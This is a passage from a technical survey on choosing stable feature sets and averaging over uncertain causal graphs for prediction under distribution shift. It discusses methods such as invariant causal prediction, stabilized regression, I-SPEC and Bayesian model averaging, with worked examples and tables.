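Either symptom alone is safe, but using both opens the path at its two colliders, so there are two largest sets, one with each symptom. According to Kostin and colleagues, a collection for d features can contain 2^(d/4) sets in this way, or 1,024 for 40 features. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) also warns that the standard analysis assumes there are no hidden variables or feedback loops, and may not identify the right set when there are.

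A more ambitious list would contain the best feature set for every possible size of shift, whether or not that set is invariant. Kostin and colleagues prove that such a list can need all 2^d subsets of the d features, even with full causal knowledge. In another of their cases, all but one of the features are parents of Y and a single known variable shifts, and the list still needs at least 2^(d−1) + 1 sets, or 513 for ten features. Without causal knowledge, the analyst has to start from all subsets anyway. In Kostin and colleagues' gene expression experiment, for example, no feature set passed the invariance tests, and they trained 512 linear models, one for each subset of nine genes.

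### Working with a whole class of graphs

A Markov equivalence class can contain too many graphs to examine one at a time. Kostin and colleagues point out that graphical criteria can be used to check a feature set directly against the CPDAG or PAG of the class. *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, 2015) had earlier described another solution, for estimating the effects of interventions. Its program stores the class as a set of logical constraints, and a constraint solver finds one graph that satisfies them. The program derives a formula for the effect in that graph and records the d-separations that the derivation needs. This formula is valid in every graph with those d-separations, so the program excludes all those graphs at once, and the solver finds another. When no graphs remain, the program returns the set of estimates, with "NA" added if the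 effect cannot be calculated in at least one graph. An analyst could build a candidate collection in the same way, by finding the sets for one graph and excluding every graph that gives the same sets.

This still assumes the class is correct. If near-cancellations in the data make a search return different classes on different resamples, keeping several is safer. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification beyond Markov Equivalence* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for identifying a causal effect from several candidate classes combined with background knowledge.

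### Selecting features without knowing the graph or the shift set

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, have data on everything except Y in the target domain. They treat the domain as one more variable, C, which is 0 in the source domains and 1 in the target domain. Other context variables, such as the dose of a drug, distinguish the source domains from one another. A feature set is safe if it d-separates C from Y. Nobody can test this directly, because Y is missing whenever C is 1, so the method infers it from other independences. Its main assumptions are:

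- The measured variables do not affect the context variables and share no hidden causes with them.
- The data, context variables included, are faithful to a causal graph.
- Every conditional independence that involves Y in the source domains also holds in the target domain.
- C has no direct effect on Y, so Y is not in the shift set.

Magliacane and colleagues describe the last assumption as strong but think that the problem is unsolvable without something like it.

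For example, suppose researchers give mice different doses of a drug and measure X1, Y and X3 in their blood. In the source domains, Y depends on the dose but is independent of it given X1. The dose therefore affects Y only through X1. No hidden cause links X1 and Y, because if one did, conditioning on X1 would make the dose and Y dependent. X3 is independent of the dose given Y, so it is downstream of Y. A change of domain can then affect Y only through X1, so {X1} is safe in every graph that fits these facts. Ordinary feature selection would choose both X1 and X3, and the resulting predictions could fail badly if the mechanism of X3 changes.

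The program ranks all feature sets by their error in the source domains. Starting with the best, it passes each one to an automatic theorem prover, which may prove that the set is safe, prove that it is not, or do neither. The program uses the first set with a proof of safety and makes no prediction if there is none. (With real data the independence tests can contradict each other, so the program weights them and accepts a set if the balance of evidence is in its favor.)

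Magliacane and colleagues simulated 200 linear systems with three measured variables and hidden causes. With 1,000 samples per domain and large shifts, the program gave an answer for 121 of them. Its advantage over feature selection with random forests grew with the size of the shift, but it seemed to do worse when shifts were very small. They also made 1,000 small datasets from measurements of mouse blood, using 441 normal mice and about ten mice for each of 13 gene knockouts. The program gave no answer for 170 of these datasets and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest. With so few mutant mice, the independence tests had little data. The method can also handle only about seven variables on a laptop, so it suits a small neighbourhood of the target better than a full table of features.

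### Stable information that no feature set keeps

Sometimes a stable predictor exists even though the only invariant feature set is the empty one. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses diagnosing pneumonia (Y) from a chest X-ray (Z) and the style of the image (X), such as its orientation and coloring. Suppose the patient's department, which is not recorded, affects both the chance of pneumonia and the style, and departments in another hospital prefer different styles. The shift node S then points to X, which makes X a collider between S and the department. Using X as a feature opens a path from S to Y through the department. Using Z also opens this path, because style affects the X-ray, so Z is downstream of X.

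However, the way the X-ray depends on pneumonia and style is the same in both hospitals. Suppose Z = Y + X + noise, where Y and the noise are independent and have variance 1. Then Z − X equals Y plus noise in every hospital, and half of this difference predicts Y with risk 1/2. A predictor that ignores both features has risk 1. In general, the analyst can use

P(Y | do(X), Z) ∝ P(Y) × P(Z | Y, X),

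where do(X) means that somebody sets the style by intervention. Both factors on the right can come from source data, and neither involves the unstable choice of style.

Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable distributions in a hierarchy with three levels, according to how precisely they remove unstable arrows from the graph:

- **Conditional distributions** use a subset of the features. Leaving out a feature to avoid one unstable arrow also loses whatever stable information it carried.
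- **Interventional distributions** remove all arrows into a variable but keep the arrows out of it, as in the X-ray example.
- **Counterfactual distributions** can remove a single arrow. If the effect of Y on Z is unstable but a hidden cause links them in a stable way, the value that Z would have had with Y set to zero keeps the stable link.

Each level includes the ones before it, so the lack of a useful invariant feature set does not rule out a stable predictor. The later levels are more precise but require more assumptions. An analyst can always estimate a conditional distribution from training data, but hidden causes can make an interventional or counterfactual distribution impossible to calculate. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations.

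### I-SPEC and the choice of shifts

*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) extended the interventional approach to uncertain graphs. The method pools data from several domains, adds the domain as a variable that no other variable can cause, and learns a PAG. The analyst then declares a set M of variables whose mechanisms may change, using the PAG to see which variables the domain might affect directly. The method searches over feature sets for distributions of the form P(Y | do(M), other features) that the data determine in the same way for every graph the PAG represents, and chooses the one that predicts best on validation data. Invariant feature sets are a special case, so the search also covers every set that d-separation in the PAG shows to be stable.

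Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals. They used 17 real features and a simulated one, the time of day of lab tests. Higher mortality was associated with morning tests at hospital 1 and night tests at hospital 3, but was unrelated to test time at hospital 2. According to the PAG, the hospital might directly affect 12 variables. They declared only two of these, lab time and type of admission, arguing that these two reflect administrative practice, while differences in physiology should influence a prediction of risk.

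They trained logistic regressions at hospital 1 and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the median AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor:

| Model | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 possible shifts | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
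| Protected against the two declared shifts | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against the two declared shifts improved performance by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other hospitals but reduced it by 0.05 at the first. The gain is small, considering that the researchers had built a reversal into the data. They also learned the graph from all three hospitals, so hospitals 2 and 3 were not entirely new to the method. Protecting against all 12 possible shifts did worse at every hospital than ignoring shifts and using all the features, even at the hospital where lab time was misleading.

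Stability more clearly improved the consistency of the predictions. Subbaswamy and Saria trained each type of model at two hospitals and compared how the two versions ranked the same patients. The median rank correlation was 0.82 for models using all features, 0.86 for models protected against two shifts and 0.90 for models protected against all 12. For the all-feature models, the correlation fell as low as 0.34.

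### Drawing up the list

To build a collection in practice, the analyst can begin by writing down the certain edges, the doubtful edges and the suspected shifts. The five-variable hospital example from the previous section has four certain edges: disease → score, make → score, smoking → priority and score → priority. The edge between smoking and disease is doubtful if we go by the data alone. Suppose the second hospital might differ in its scanner calibration, in its formula for priority or in what leads people to smoke. The shift set can then be any combination of score, priority and smoking. With two graphs and eight shift sets there are 16 pairings, but they produce only four different feature sets:

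| Shifted variables, with or without priority | If smoking → disease | If disease → smoking |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four features | All four features |
| Score | Smoking, make | Smoking, make |
| Smoking | All four features | Score, make |
| Smoking and score | Smoking, make | Make |

Next, the analyst can remove priority from the full set and remove make from the sets without the score, since these features are redundant there. This leaves {smoking, score, make}, {smoking}, {score, make} and the empty set. Their respective risks are 0.29, 0.64, 0.35 and 1 wherever the sets are invariant.

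The table also shows that the direction of the edge between smoking and disease matters only if smoking's own mechanism might change. Ruling out either that change or the arrow from disease to smoking reduces the list to {smoking, score, make} and {smoking}. Common sense already rules out the arrow here. In other cases, the analyst can use feature data from the target domain to look for changes, or discard sets whose relation to Y already varies between source domains.

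Given enough data, the larger set always does at least as well as the smaller sets in the source domain. The smaller sets are on the list to handle a shift that the source data may not contain, so their higher source error is not a reason to discard them.

The full feature set should be on the list even if no pairing produces it, and Kostin and colleagues always include it. A few labelled examples from the target domain can then help to choose among the sets. In a simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, one coefficient was 5 in training and normally distributed around 5 in the target domains. The model with all features had the lower average error until the coefficient's standard deviation exceeded about 3.1, although its worst error was always higher. They found a similar pattern in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, treating each season as a domain. In seasons not used for training,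 a random forest with all features averaged a mean squared error of 51, compared with 58 for one restricted to humidity and wind speed, the set that had looked stable across seasons. But the all-feature forest's errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the restricted one.

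## Testing and weighting feature sets by their stability across environments

With data from several training environments, an analyst can test invariance directly instead of deriving it from a graph. In the two-variable example, Z causes Y in graph A and Y causes Z in graph B, and the analyst cannot tell the two apart using data from one environment. Suppose the analyst also has data from a second environment, where an outside influence raises Z by 1 on average. Under graph A, the mean of Y rises by 0.8 and the regression of Y on Z stays the same. Under graph B, the mean of Y stays at 0, and the regression line drops by 0.8 because each value of Z now goes with a lower value of Y. So {Z} is invariant under graph A and the empty set is invariant under graph B, and the analyst can tell which holds by comparing the two environments.

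The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the environments affect, but has to assume that the environments don't change Y's mechanism. Y also must not influence which environment an observation belongs to. If a hospital divided its patients into environments by how ill they were, the relation between the disease and its causes would look different in each group even if every mechanism were the same.

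### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) developed this idea into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*. For each subset S of the features, the null hypothesis is that a single linear model holds in all the environments:

Y = β·X_S + ε,

where the coefficients β and the distribution of the noise ε are the same everywhere, and ε is independent of X_S. The analyst tests this hypothesis for every subset, including the empty one, at a level α such as 5%. A simple test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals between environments. ICP then returns the intersection of the accepted subsets, meaning the features that belong to all of them.

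With probability at least 1 − α, every feature that ICP returns is a parent of Y. The null hypothesis is true for the set of parents, so the test accepts that set with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only parents. Only this one test has to give the right answer, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for testing all 2^d subsets of d features. Accepting other sets by mistake can only make the intersection smaller. The guarantee assumes that the data include all the parents and that the linear model is correct for them.

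### Why the intersection is often empty

If the environments don't differ, every subset passes, including the empty one, and ICP returns nothing. Near-duplicate features can have the same effect. If a hospital records smoking with both a questionnaire and a blood test, a set with only the questionnaire and a set with only the blood test may both pass, and then the intersection contains neither measure. Kostin and colleagues add that in practice the intersection often misses parents because the environments are not diverse enough or a hidden variable confounds Y.

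Small samples make the problem worse. In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 cause Y, while X3 and X4 are effects of Y. Suppose there are two training environments and the only difference between them is that the mean of X1 is higher by 1 in one of them. With unlimited data, the test accepts the eight subsets that contain X1 and rejects the other eight, so ICP returns {X1}. With limited data, it often accepts some of the others too. If the test looks for a difference in the regression's intercept at the 5% level, the approximate probability of accepting each of them is:

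| Subset without X1 | 100 observations per environment | 400 observations per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 2% | under 1% |
| X2 | under 1% | under 1% |
| X3 alone, or X4 alone | 49% | 2% |
| X2 with X3, or X2 with X4 | 21% | under 1% |
| X3, X4 | 68% | 15% |
| X2, X3, X4 | 43% | 1% |

The set {X3, X4} is the hardest to reject because its members track Y closely and so account for most of the change in X1. The mean residual shifts only a seventh as much as X1 does. With 100 observations per environment, the test accepts this set in about two out of three samples. When it does, the intersection of the accepted sets is almost always empty, because {X3, X4} and {X1} share no features.

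This caution suits causal claims. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease mainly wants to avoid false claims, and an empty result only means that the data do not yet support a causal claim. But a predictor built on the empty set always predicts the mean. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues conclude that ICP performs very badly at prediction. Finding only some of the parents isn't safe either, as the four-feature example showed.

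### Selecting the most predictive accepted set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test the same subsets but use the results differently. Their algorithm fits a linear regression on each subset with part of the pooled data and calculates the residuals on the rest. It accepts the subset if a test finds no difference in the distribution of the residuals between environments. Among the accepted subsets, it chooses the one with the smallest validation error. If all the environments are identical, the algorithm chooses the full set of features, whereas ICP returns the empty set.

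Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two tests. Levene's test, for Gaussian data, compares the variance of the residuals between environments. They argue that the residual means are zero anyway if the regression has an intercept, but a single intercept for the pooled data only makes the overall mean zero, and the means within environments can still differ. In the four-feature example, a change in the mean of X1 leaves all the residual variances the same, so Levene's test would have no power to reject any subset. The other test uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence, to check whether the residuals are independent of the environment label, so it can detect a difference in means.

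Lowering the significance level makes the test accept more subsets, which has opposite effects on the two methods. For ICP, it shrinks the intersection and makes the result more conservative. For the selection method, it gives the algorithm more subsets to choose from, and at a level of zero the algorithm accepts every subset and picks the all-feature model. An analyst who sets a low level out of habit therefore gets less protection against shifts from the selection method.

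In simulations with three causes and three effects of Y and 4,000 observations per environment, the algorithm predicted about as well as a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training environments. The search took 0.07 seconds with six features and 1.6 seconds with ten. It is not feasible with 30 features because they have about a billion subsets. A greedy search that adds or removes one feature at a time took 1.2 seconds with 30 features, but it has no theoretical guarantee. The analyst can also select features with the lasso first and search only subsets of those.

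The optimality theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues covers only target domains in which the feature set is still invariant. The algorithm tests invariance only on the training environments, so the theorem may not apply to the set it selects. The main, linear version of the theorem also requires Y to be a linear function of the invariant features plus noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution in every training environment.

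They also compare average risks. In their model, an effect of Y has a coefficient that varies randomly between environments with mean zero, and nothing else changes. The average risk of pooled least squares on all features is then at least as high as the invariant predictor's. If the coefficient's mean is not zero, the same holds for a given set of training environments once the variance is large enough relative to that mean. The invariant predictor's advantage depends on having few training environments, whose coefficients may not be representative. With very many, pooled least squares has the lowest average risk of any linear predictor over environments of the same kind.

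### Averaging the stable and predictive sets

Choosing a single set wastes information if several do almost equally well. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister and colleagues propose averaging them instead. Their method, *stabilized regression*, has four steps:

1. Fit a regression on each subset, and give it a stability score and a prediction score. The stability score can be the p-value of an invariance test, and the prediction score can be the negative mean squared error.
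2. Discard the subsets whose stability score is below a cut-off, such as a p-value of 0.05.
3. Find the best prediction score among the remaining subsets, and use bootstrap samples to estimate how much it varies by chance. Discard the subsets that score worse than this variation can explain.
4. Give the remaining subsets equal weights and average their predictions.

A subset that fails either cut-off therefore has a weight of zero, and each of the K subsets that pass both has a weight of 1/K. Bayesian Invariant Prediction instead calculates posterior probabilities for the subsets. Adding up the weights of all the subsets that contain a feature gives a measure of that feature's importance. Pfister and colleagues applied the method to multi-omic data, which combine measurements of several kinds of molecule, to generate hypotheses about what particular genes do. For that purpose, it is useful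 to separate genes with a stable relation to the target from genes that predict it well only in some environments.

The average is less sensitive to small differences in validation error than a single selection is. However, both methods assess stability on the training environments, so neither protects against a shift that is absent from them.

### When the training environments vary too little

The four-feature example shows how serious this limitation can be. As before, only X1 varies between the training environments, and the analyst now has unlimited data. In the target domain, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each gain a constant t. The eight accepted sets have these risks:

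| Accepted set | Risk in training | Risk in the target domain | Target risk at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 + t² | 11.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| X1, X3 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 1.67 |
| X1, X4 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 1.67 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 + t²/4 | 2.75 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| X1, X3, X4 | 2/5 | 2/5 + t²/25 | 0.76 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 1.33 |

ICP returns {X1}, which is causally correct because X1 is a parent of Y. But this set has the highest risk of the eight, both in training and in the target domain. It leaves out X2, so any shift in X2 adds directly to its prediction error. The most predictive accepted set contains all four features, so the selection method returns the all-feature model. That model has the lowest target risk of the eight only for shifts up to about 0.97.

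In this example, stabilized regression can become less robust as the sample grows. In a small sample, the prediction cut-off might keep the four sets with a training risk of at most 1/2. The average of their predictors has a target risk of about 0.34 + 0.067t². At t = 3 this is 0.94, compared with 1.33 for the all-feature model. With more data, the differences in prediction become clear enough that only the full set passes the cut-off, so the average becomes the all-feature model.

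Accepting a feature set therefore means only that the test has not yet found a violation of invariance in the training environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 repetitions. When the effects of Y did not vary between the training environments, their algorithm usually included them. When some effects did vary, it excluded those in a large share of the repetitions and usually kept the others. The analyst needs environments in which other variables change, or outside knowledge about what could change, because more observations from the same environments do not help.

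The accepted sets can still serve as a candidate collection, as Kostin and colleagues suggest. The set of Y's parents always satisfies the null hypothesis, so barring testing errors, the collection contains at least one set that remains invariant in the target domain, as long as Y's mechanism does not change. In the example, it includes the best invariant set, {X1, X2, X4}. The analyst can also use ICP's result as partial knowledge of the graph to build a collection in which every set contains X1.

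When an application needs a cautious answer before any target data are available, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest that the analyst could report the predictions from all the accepted sets or take the union of their confidence intervals. The choice of set matters little for a patient whose predictions are close together, but if they are far apart, the data from the training environments are not enough to choose between them.

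### Binary, count and survival outcomes

The original ICP assumes that the outcome is a linear function of its parents plus noise, which doesn't fit outcomes such as death or the number of hospital visits. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends ICP to binary, ordered, count and censored outcomes. An outcome is censored if, for example, a patient is still alive when the study ends, so only a minimum survival time is known. The extended method, TRAMICP, uses transformation models, a family that includes logistic regression and the Cox model for survival times.

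For a binary outcome and two environments, TRAMICP does the following for each subset:

1. It fits a logistic regression of Y on the subset and subtracts the predicted probability from each outcome.
2. It predicts the environment from the same features with a random forest and subtracts that prediction from the environment label.
3. It tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

If the residuals are correlated, the environment carries information about Y that the features do not, so the method rejects the subset. As in ICP, the result is the intersection of the accepted subsets. In one simulated example, X1 causes Y, and X2 is an effect of Y that the environment also influences directly. With 500 observations, the residuals were uncorrelated for {X1} but not for {X2} or {X1, X2}, although {X1, X2} predicts Y more accurately.

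If any feature is continuous, a test of whether Y is independent of the environment given the features needs further assumptions to both control its false rejections and have useful power. Assuming a transformation model for Y given its parents makes a useful test possible, and the other variables can follow almost any model. Kook and colleagues prove that their correlation test controls its rate of false rejections in large samples under mild conditions. For simpler models, they also provide a Wald test of whether the environment has any effect of its own or changes the effect of a feature.

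Assuming a model form does not remove the need for environments. Kook and colleagues show that two causal models can both satisfy the assumption and produce the same observational distribution, yet give Y different parents. If the environment affects Y directly and faithfulness holds, TRAMICP tends to return an uninformative answer rather than a wrong one. Their case study uses the method to look for features that affect how long critically ill hospital patients live. An incomplete answer to this causal question can still be useful, but a hospital that wanted to predict survival elsewhere would still have the problem that the method can miss some of Y's parents.

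### Larger tables and the price in accuracy

Testing every subset soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, avoid this by restricting the form of the classifier. A set covering machine builds a rule such as "positive if A is above 3 and B is below 7" by adding one threshold at a time. A case that fails any threshold is negative. The invariant version makes two changes:

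- Before adding a threshold, the algorithm considers the training cases that would fail it. If the share of true positives among them differs between environments, it skips the threshold.
- It stops once the share of true positives among the remaining cases no longer differs between environments.

The running time grows linearly with the number of thresholds, but the analyst has to assume that Y follows such a rule, apart from noise.

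Godon and colleagues simulated two environments with 10,000 observations each. Y had two parents and an effect that predicted Y better than the parents did. They then added irrelevant features and counted how often each method used only the two parents. A nonlinear version of ICP succeeded in at least 96% of runs with up to five irrelevant features, in 9% with six and in none with seven. It probably failed because its tests lose power as they condition on more features, so it accepts sets that lack a parent. The invariant set covering machine succeeded in at least 96% of runs with up to seven irrelevant features and in 94% with 200. Ordinary set covering machines and decision trees never succeeded.

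They also used six real tasks from the benchmark in which Nastl and Hardt compared causal and all-feature models. The table shows the share of test cases that each classifier got wrong:

| Task | Features (known causes) | Ordinary machine | Invariant machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving food stamps | 239 (137) | 19% | 19% |
| High or low income | 232 (66) | 27% | 32% |
| Solving a problem in an online tutor | 26 (20) | 7% | 11% |
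| College completion rate | 118 (11) | 8% | 11% |
| Return to hospital with diabetes | 183 (37) | 38% | 46% |
| Use of health care | 3,595 (120) | 27% | 34% |

The invariant machine found more known causes than the ordinary one in four tasks and about as many in a fifth. Its error rate was about 50% higher than the ordinary machine's in the tutoring task and close to that of random guessing for diabetes patients, though Godon and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. The test data were a random half of each dataset, so both environments appeared in training and testing. The results therefore measure how much accuracy is lost through the restriction when nothing changes, but not whether the restriction helps in a new domain.

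### Checking a model after training

The *normalised sensitivity ratio* is a method for auditing an existing model without retraining it. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, designed it for data from at least three environments, one of which serves as a reference. For each of the other environments, the analyst replaces the values of one feature with random values of that feature from the reference environment and records the average absolute change in the model's output. The ratio is

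variance of these average changes / (their mean)².

The ratio is 0 if the average change is 0.9 in all three environments, and about 0.11 if the average changes are 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1. The method treats features with a ratio near zero as causal and the rest as spurious.

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that this is correct for linear models if the causal features have the same distribution in every environment and the means of the spurious features shift by different distances from the reference. If the means shift by equal distances, say by 1 and −1, the ratio is zero for every feature. The ratio also works poorly when shifts are small, because halving a small shift divides it by about 16. In simulations that met the conditions and had at least five environments and large enough shifts, the ratio separated causal from spurious features perfectly.

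The first condition is much stronger than the one ICP needs, which allows the parents' distribution to change. In a linear model, the feature's coefficient cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between environments. Suppose the four-feature example had several training environments that differed by unequal amounts in the mean of X1. The means of X3 and X4 would shift with it, so the ratio would be positive for X1, X3 and X4 and zero for X2. The method would label X1 as spurious, although X1 is the one feature that ICP correctly identifies as a parent. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can misclassify causal features whose distribution shifts.

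They tested the ratio on the bicycle rental records, using five groups of months as environments. They counted eight of the 12 features as causal (temperature, felt temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, hour, working day and holiday) and the other four as non-causal (season, month, day of the week and year). The best versions of the method had a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked as most causal, compared with 0.67 for choosing seven features at random. The paper describes this as finding six of the eight causal features, but six out of seven would be a precision of 0.86, and 0.75 corresponds to an average of 5.25 causal features. The paper also reports that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly with four false negatives, but four false negatives would leave at most eight classified correctly.

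The theory can be used to predict which features the ratio is most likely to misclassify. Average temperature differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between the environments, so the ratio should label temperature, and probably felt temperature, as spurious. The days of the week are spread almost evenly over any group of months, so day of the week should look causal. In a second test, on wine quality, six of 11 features counted as causal, and the best precision among the top seven was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a random choice. The ratio is better suited to finding features affected by equipment offsets or batch effects when the analyst already has good reason to think that the distribution of the causes is stable.

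## Averaging predictions over plausible graphs

The candidate collection often still has several members after every available test. If the graphs behind them are not equally believable, the analyst can give each graph a probability and combine the predictions instead of choosing one. This is *Bayesian model averaging* with causal graphs as the models. The averaged prediction for feature values x is

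P(Y | x) = Σ P(G | data) × P_G(Y | x),

where the sum runs over the graphs G. The weights P(G | data) form the *graph posterior*, the probabilities of the graphs after combining prior beliefs with the data. P_G(Y | x) is the distribution of Y at x if G is the true graph.

The last term has to describe the target domain. In the training domain, Markov-equivalent graphs can all produce the same joint distribution and therefore the same P(Y | x), so averaging over them changes nothing. In the two-variable example, graph A (Z causes Y) and graph B (Y causes Z) both predict 0.8Z on the training data, so any weighted average is also 0.8Z, which is the all-feature model. Graphs that are not equivalent can give slightly different estimates in a small sample, so averaging might reduce estimation noise, but it does not protect against a shift.

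In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a neural network on simulated causal systems and tested it with and without the true graph as an extra input. The results fit this argument. Adding the graph reduced the mean squared error from 0.765 to 0.739 when someone assigned the treatment from outside, and from 0.607 to 0.572 for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to the same individual under another treatment. For ordinary prediction, the error was 0.537 without the graph and 0.538 with it.

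The analyst therefore has to derive a predictor from each graph for the expected shift before averaging. One way is to use the graph's largest invariant feature set, which requires a shift set but no shift size. Another is to specify the size as well and find the predictor with the lowest risk. For a shift of size 2 in Z, graph B gives c = 0 by the first method and c = 0.16 by the second.

If the shift set is uncertain too, the sum runs over pairings of a graph with a shift set. In the five-variable hospital example, the 16 pairings led to only four feature sets, so the analyst can add up the weights of pairings that lead to the same set. Suppose the analyst treats the uncertainties as independent and gives a probability of 90% to the arrow from smoking to disease, 50% to a change in scanner calibration and 20% to a change in what leads people to smoke. The sets {smoking, score, make} and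 {smoking} then get 49% each, and {score, make} and the empty set get 1% each.

### The two-graph example

Let p be the probability of graph A, and let the shift of +t or −t enter Z as before. Weighting the two earlier risk formulas by p and 1 − p gives

expected risk of cZ = (r − c)²(1 + pt²) + (1 − p)c²t² + 1 − r².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best coefficient:

c = r(1 + pt²)/(1 + t²).

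The best coefficient is r under graph A alone and r/(1 + t²) under graph B alone. Their average with weights p and 1 − p is exactly the formula above. For r = 0.8, t = 2 and p = 0.7, the options compare as follows:

| Choice | c | Risk if A is true | Risk if B is true | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 0.8 | 0.360 | 2.920 | 1.128 |
| Commit to B, shift size known | 0.16 | 2.408 | 0.872 | 1.947 |
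| Ignore Z | 0 | 3.560 | 1.000 | 2.792 |
| Average | 0.608 | 0.544 | 1.876 | 0.944 |

Averaging has the lowest expected risk, but it is not the best choice under either graph. If B is true, averaging has a risk of 1.876, which is well below the 2.920 from committing to A but almost twice the risk of ignoring Z.

The expected saving from averaging, compared with committing to A, is

(1 − p)² × [rt²/(1 + t²)]² × (1 + t²).

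The first factor measures doubt about A, the second how far apart the two graphs' best coefficients are, and the third how quickly the risk rises as c moves away from its best value. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) reaches the same three conditions for decisions in general. With t = 2, the saving is 0.51 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.7 and about 0.005 at p = 0.95. With p = 0.7 and a mild shift of t = 0.5, it is only 0.003.

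### Averaging risks instead of predictors

Averaging the two best coefficients gives the best coefficient here only because Z has the same mean square, 1 + t², under both graphs. In general, the analyst should average the risks and then find the predictor that minimizes their average.

The hospital example shows the difference. Suppose the scanner calibration either stays the same or raises every score by 2, each with probability one half. The blanket predictor is right for the first case and the predictor from smoking alone is right for the second. Mixtures of the two have these risks:

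| Weight on the blanket predictor | Risk with no shift | Risk if scores rise by 2 | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 2.73 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 22% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Weighting each predictor by its probability of being right gives the 50% mixture, which does worse than smoking alone. The best mixture gives the blanket predictor much less weight, because that predictor loses far more from a shift than it gains when nothing changes. (The analyst could also use features from the second hospital to update the probabilities before mixing.)

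Kaptein proves that minimizing the posterior expected loss is optimal on average if the true graph and its parameters are drawn from the analyst's prior. His example against averaging applies only to averaging the actions recommended under each graph. In the example, an action avoids a large loss only if its effect exceeds a threshold, and two equally probable graphs imply effects of opposite sign. Averaging the two recommended actions gives roughly no action, which incurs the loss under both graphs. A rule that minimizes the expected loss would not choose an action that is certain to incur the full loss.

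### Where the weights come from

Bayes' rule gives each graph a weight proportional to

P(G) × P(data | G),

where P(G) is the prior and P(data | G) is the probability of the data, averaged over the graph's possible parameter values. A common approximation to the logarithm of P(data | G) is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the maximized log-likelihood minus (k/2) log n for k parameters and n observations.

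Suppose two linear Gaussian graphs have equal prior probability and differ in a single arrow, and the partial correlation that the arrow would account for is 0.2 in the sample. With 100 observations, the posterior probability of the graph with the arrow is about 43%, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.99%. Uncertainty about whether two variables share an edge can therefore shrink very quickly as the sample grows.

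But equivalent linear Gaussian graphs have the same BIC at every sample size, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior, however much data is collected. The 70% for graph A therefore has to come from knowledge outside the data.

Even a prior that looks neutral involves a choice. For tobacco price, smoking and disease alone, the equivalence class has three graphs. Two of them include an arrow from smoking to the disease, so equal weights on graphs give that arrow a probability of 2/3. Some methods instead give equal weights to orderings of the variables, where arrows can only point from earlier variables to later ones. The graph in which smoking causes both other variables fits two orderings, and each of the two chains fits one, so the probability becomes 3/4.

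There are 25 graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so analysts usually have to approximate the posterior:

- **Sampling over graphs** starts with one graph and repeatedly proposes to add, remove or reverse an arrow. The sampler accepts or rejects each proposal in such a way that, in the long run, it visits graphs in proportion to their posterior probability.
- **Sampling over orderings** moves between orderings instead. Within an ordering no loops can arise, so the program can weigh the possible parents of each variable separately.
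- **Variational methods** choose a simple family of distributions, such as one with a separate probability for each arrow, and search for the member closest to the posterior.
- **Amortized methods** use a neural network pretrained on simulated datasets, like TabCausal, to approximate the posterior without a new search.

Amortized methods can be much faster. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own pretrained network with DiBS, which fits a posterior over graphs to each new dataset. On a simulated production line with 53 observed variables, it reports that DiBS took about 48,000 seconds and the pretrained network took about 0.12 seconds.

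A fast network can still give unreliable probabilities. Zhu and colleagues tested their network on an example where Z affects a treatment T, T affects Y, and U affects both T and Y. The network gave the four true arrows probabilities between 0.78 and 0.997. It also gave a probability of 0.46 to an arrow from U to Z, although U and Z are independent.

Kaptein instead used the bootstrap and took the share of resamples favouring each causal direction as that direction's probability. He calls this a heuristic, not a true posterior. It works only if the data contain evidence of the direction, such as a nonlinear relation.

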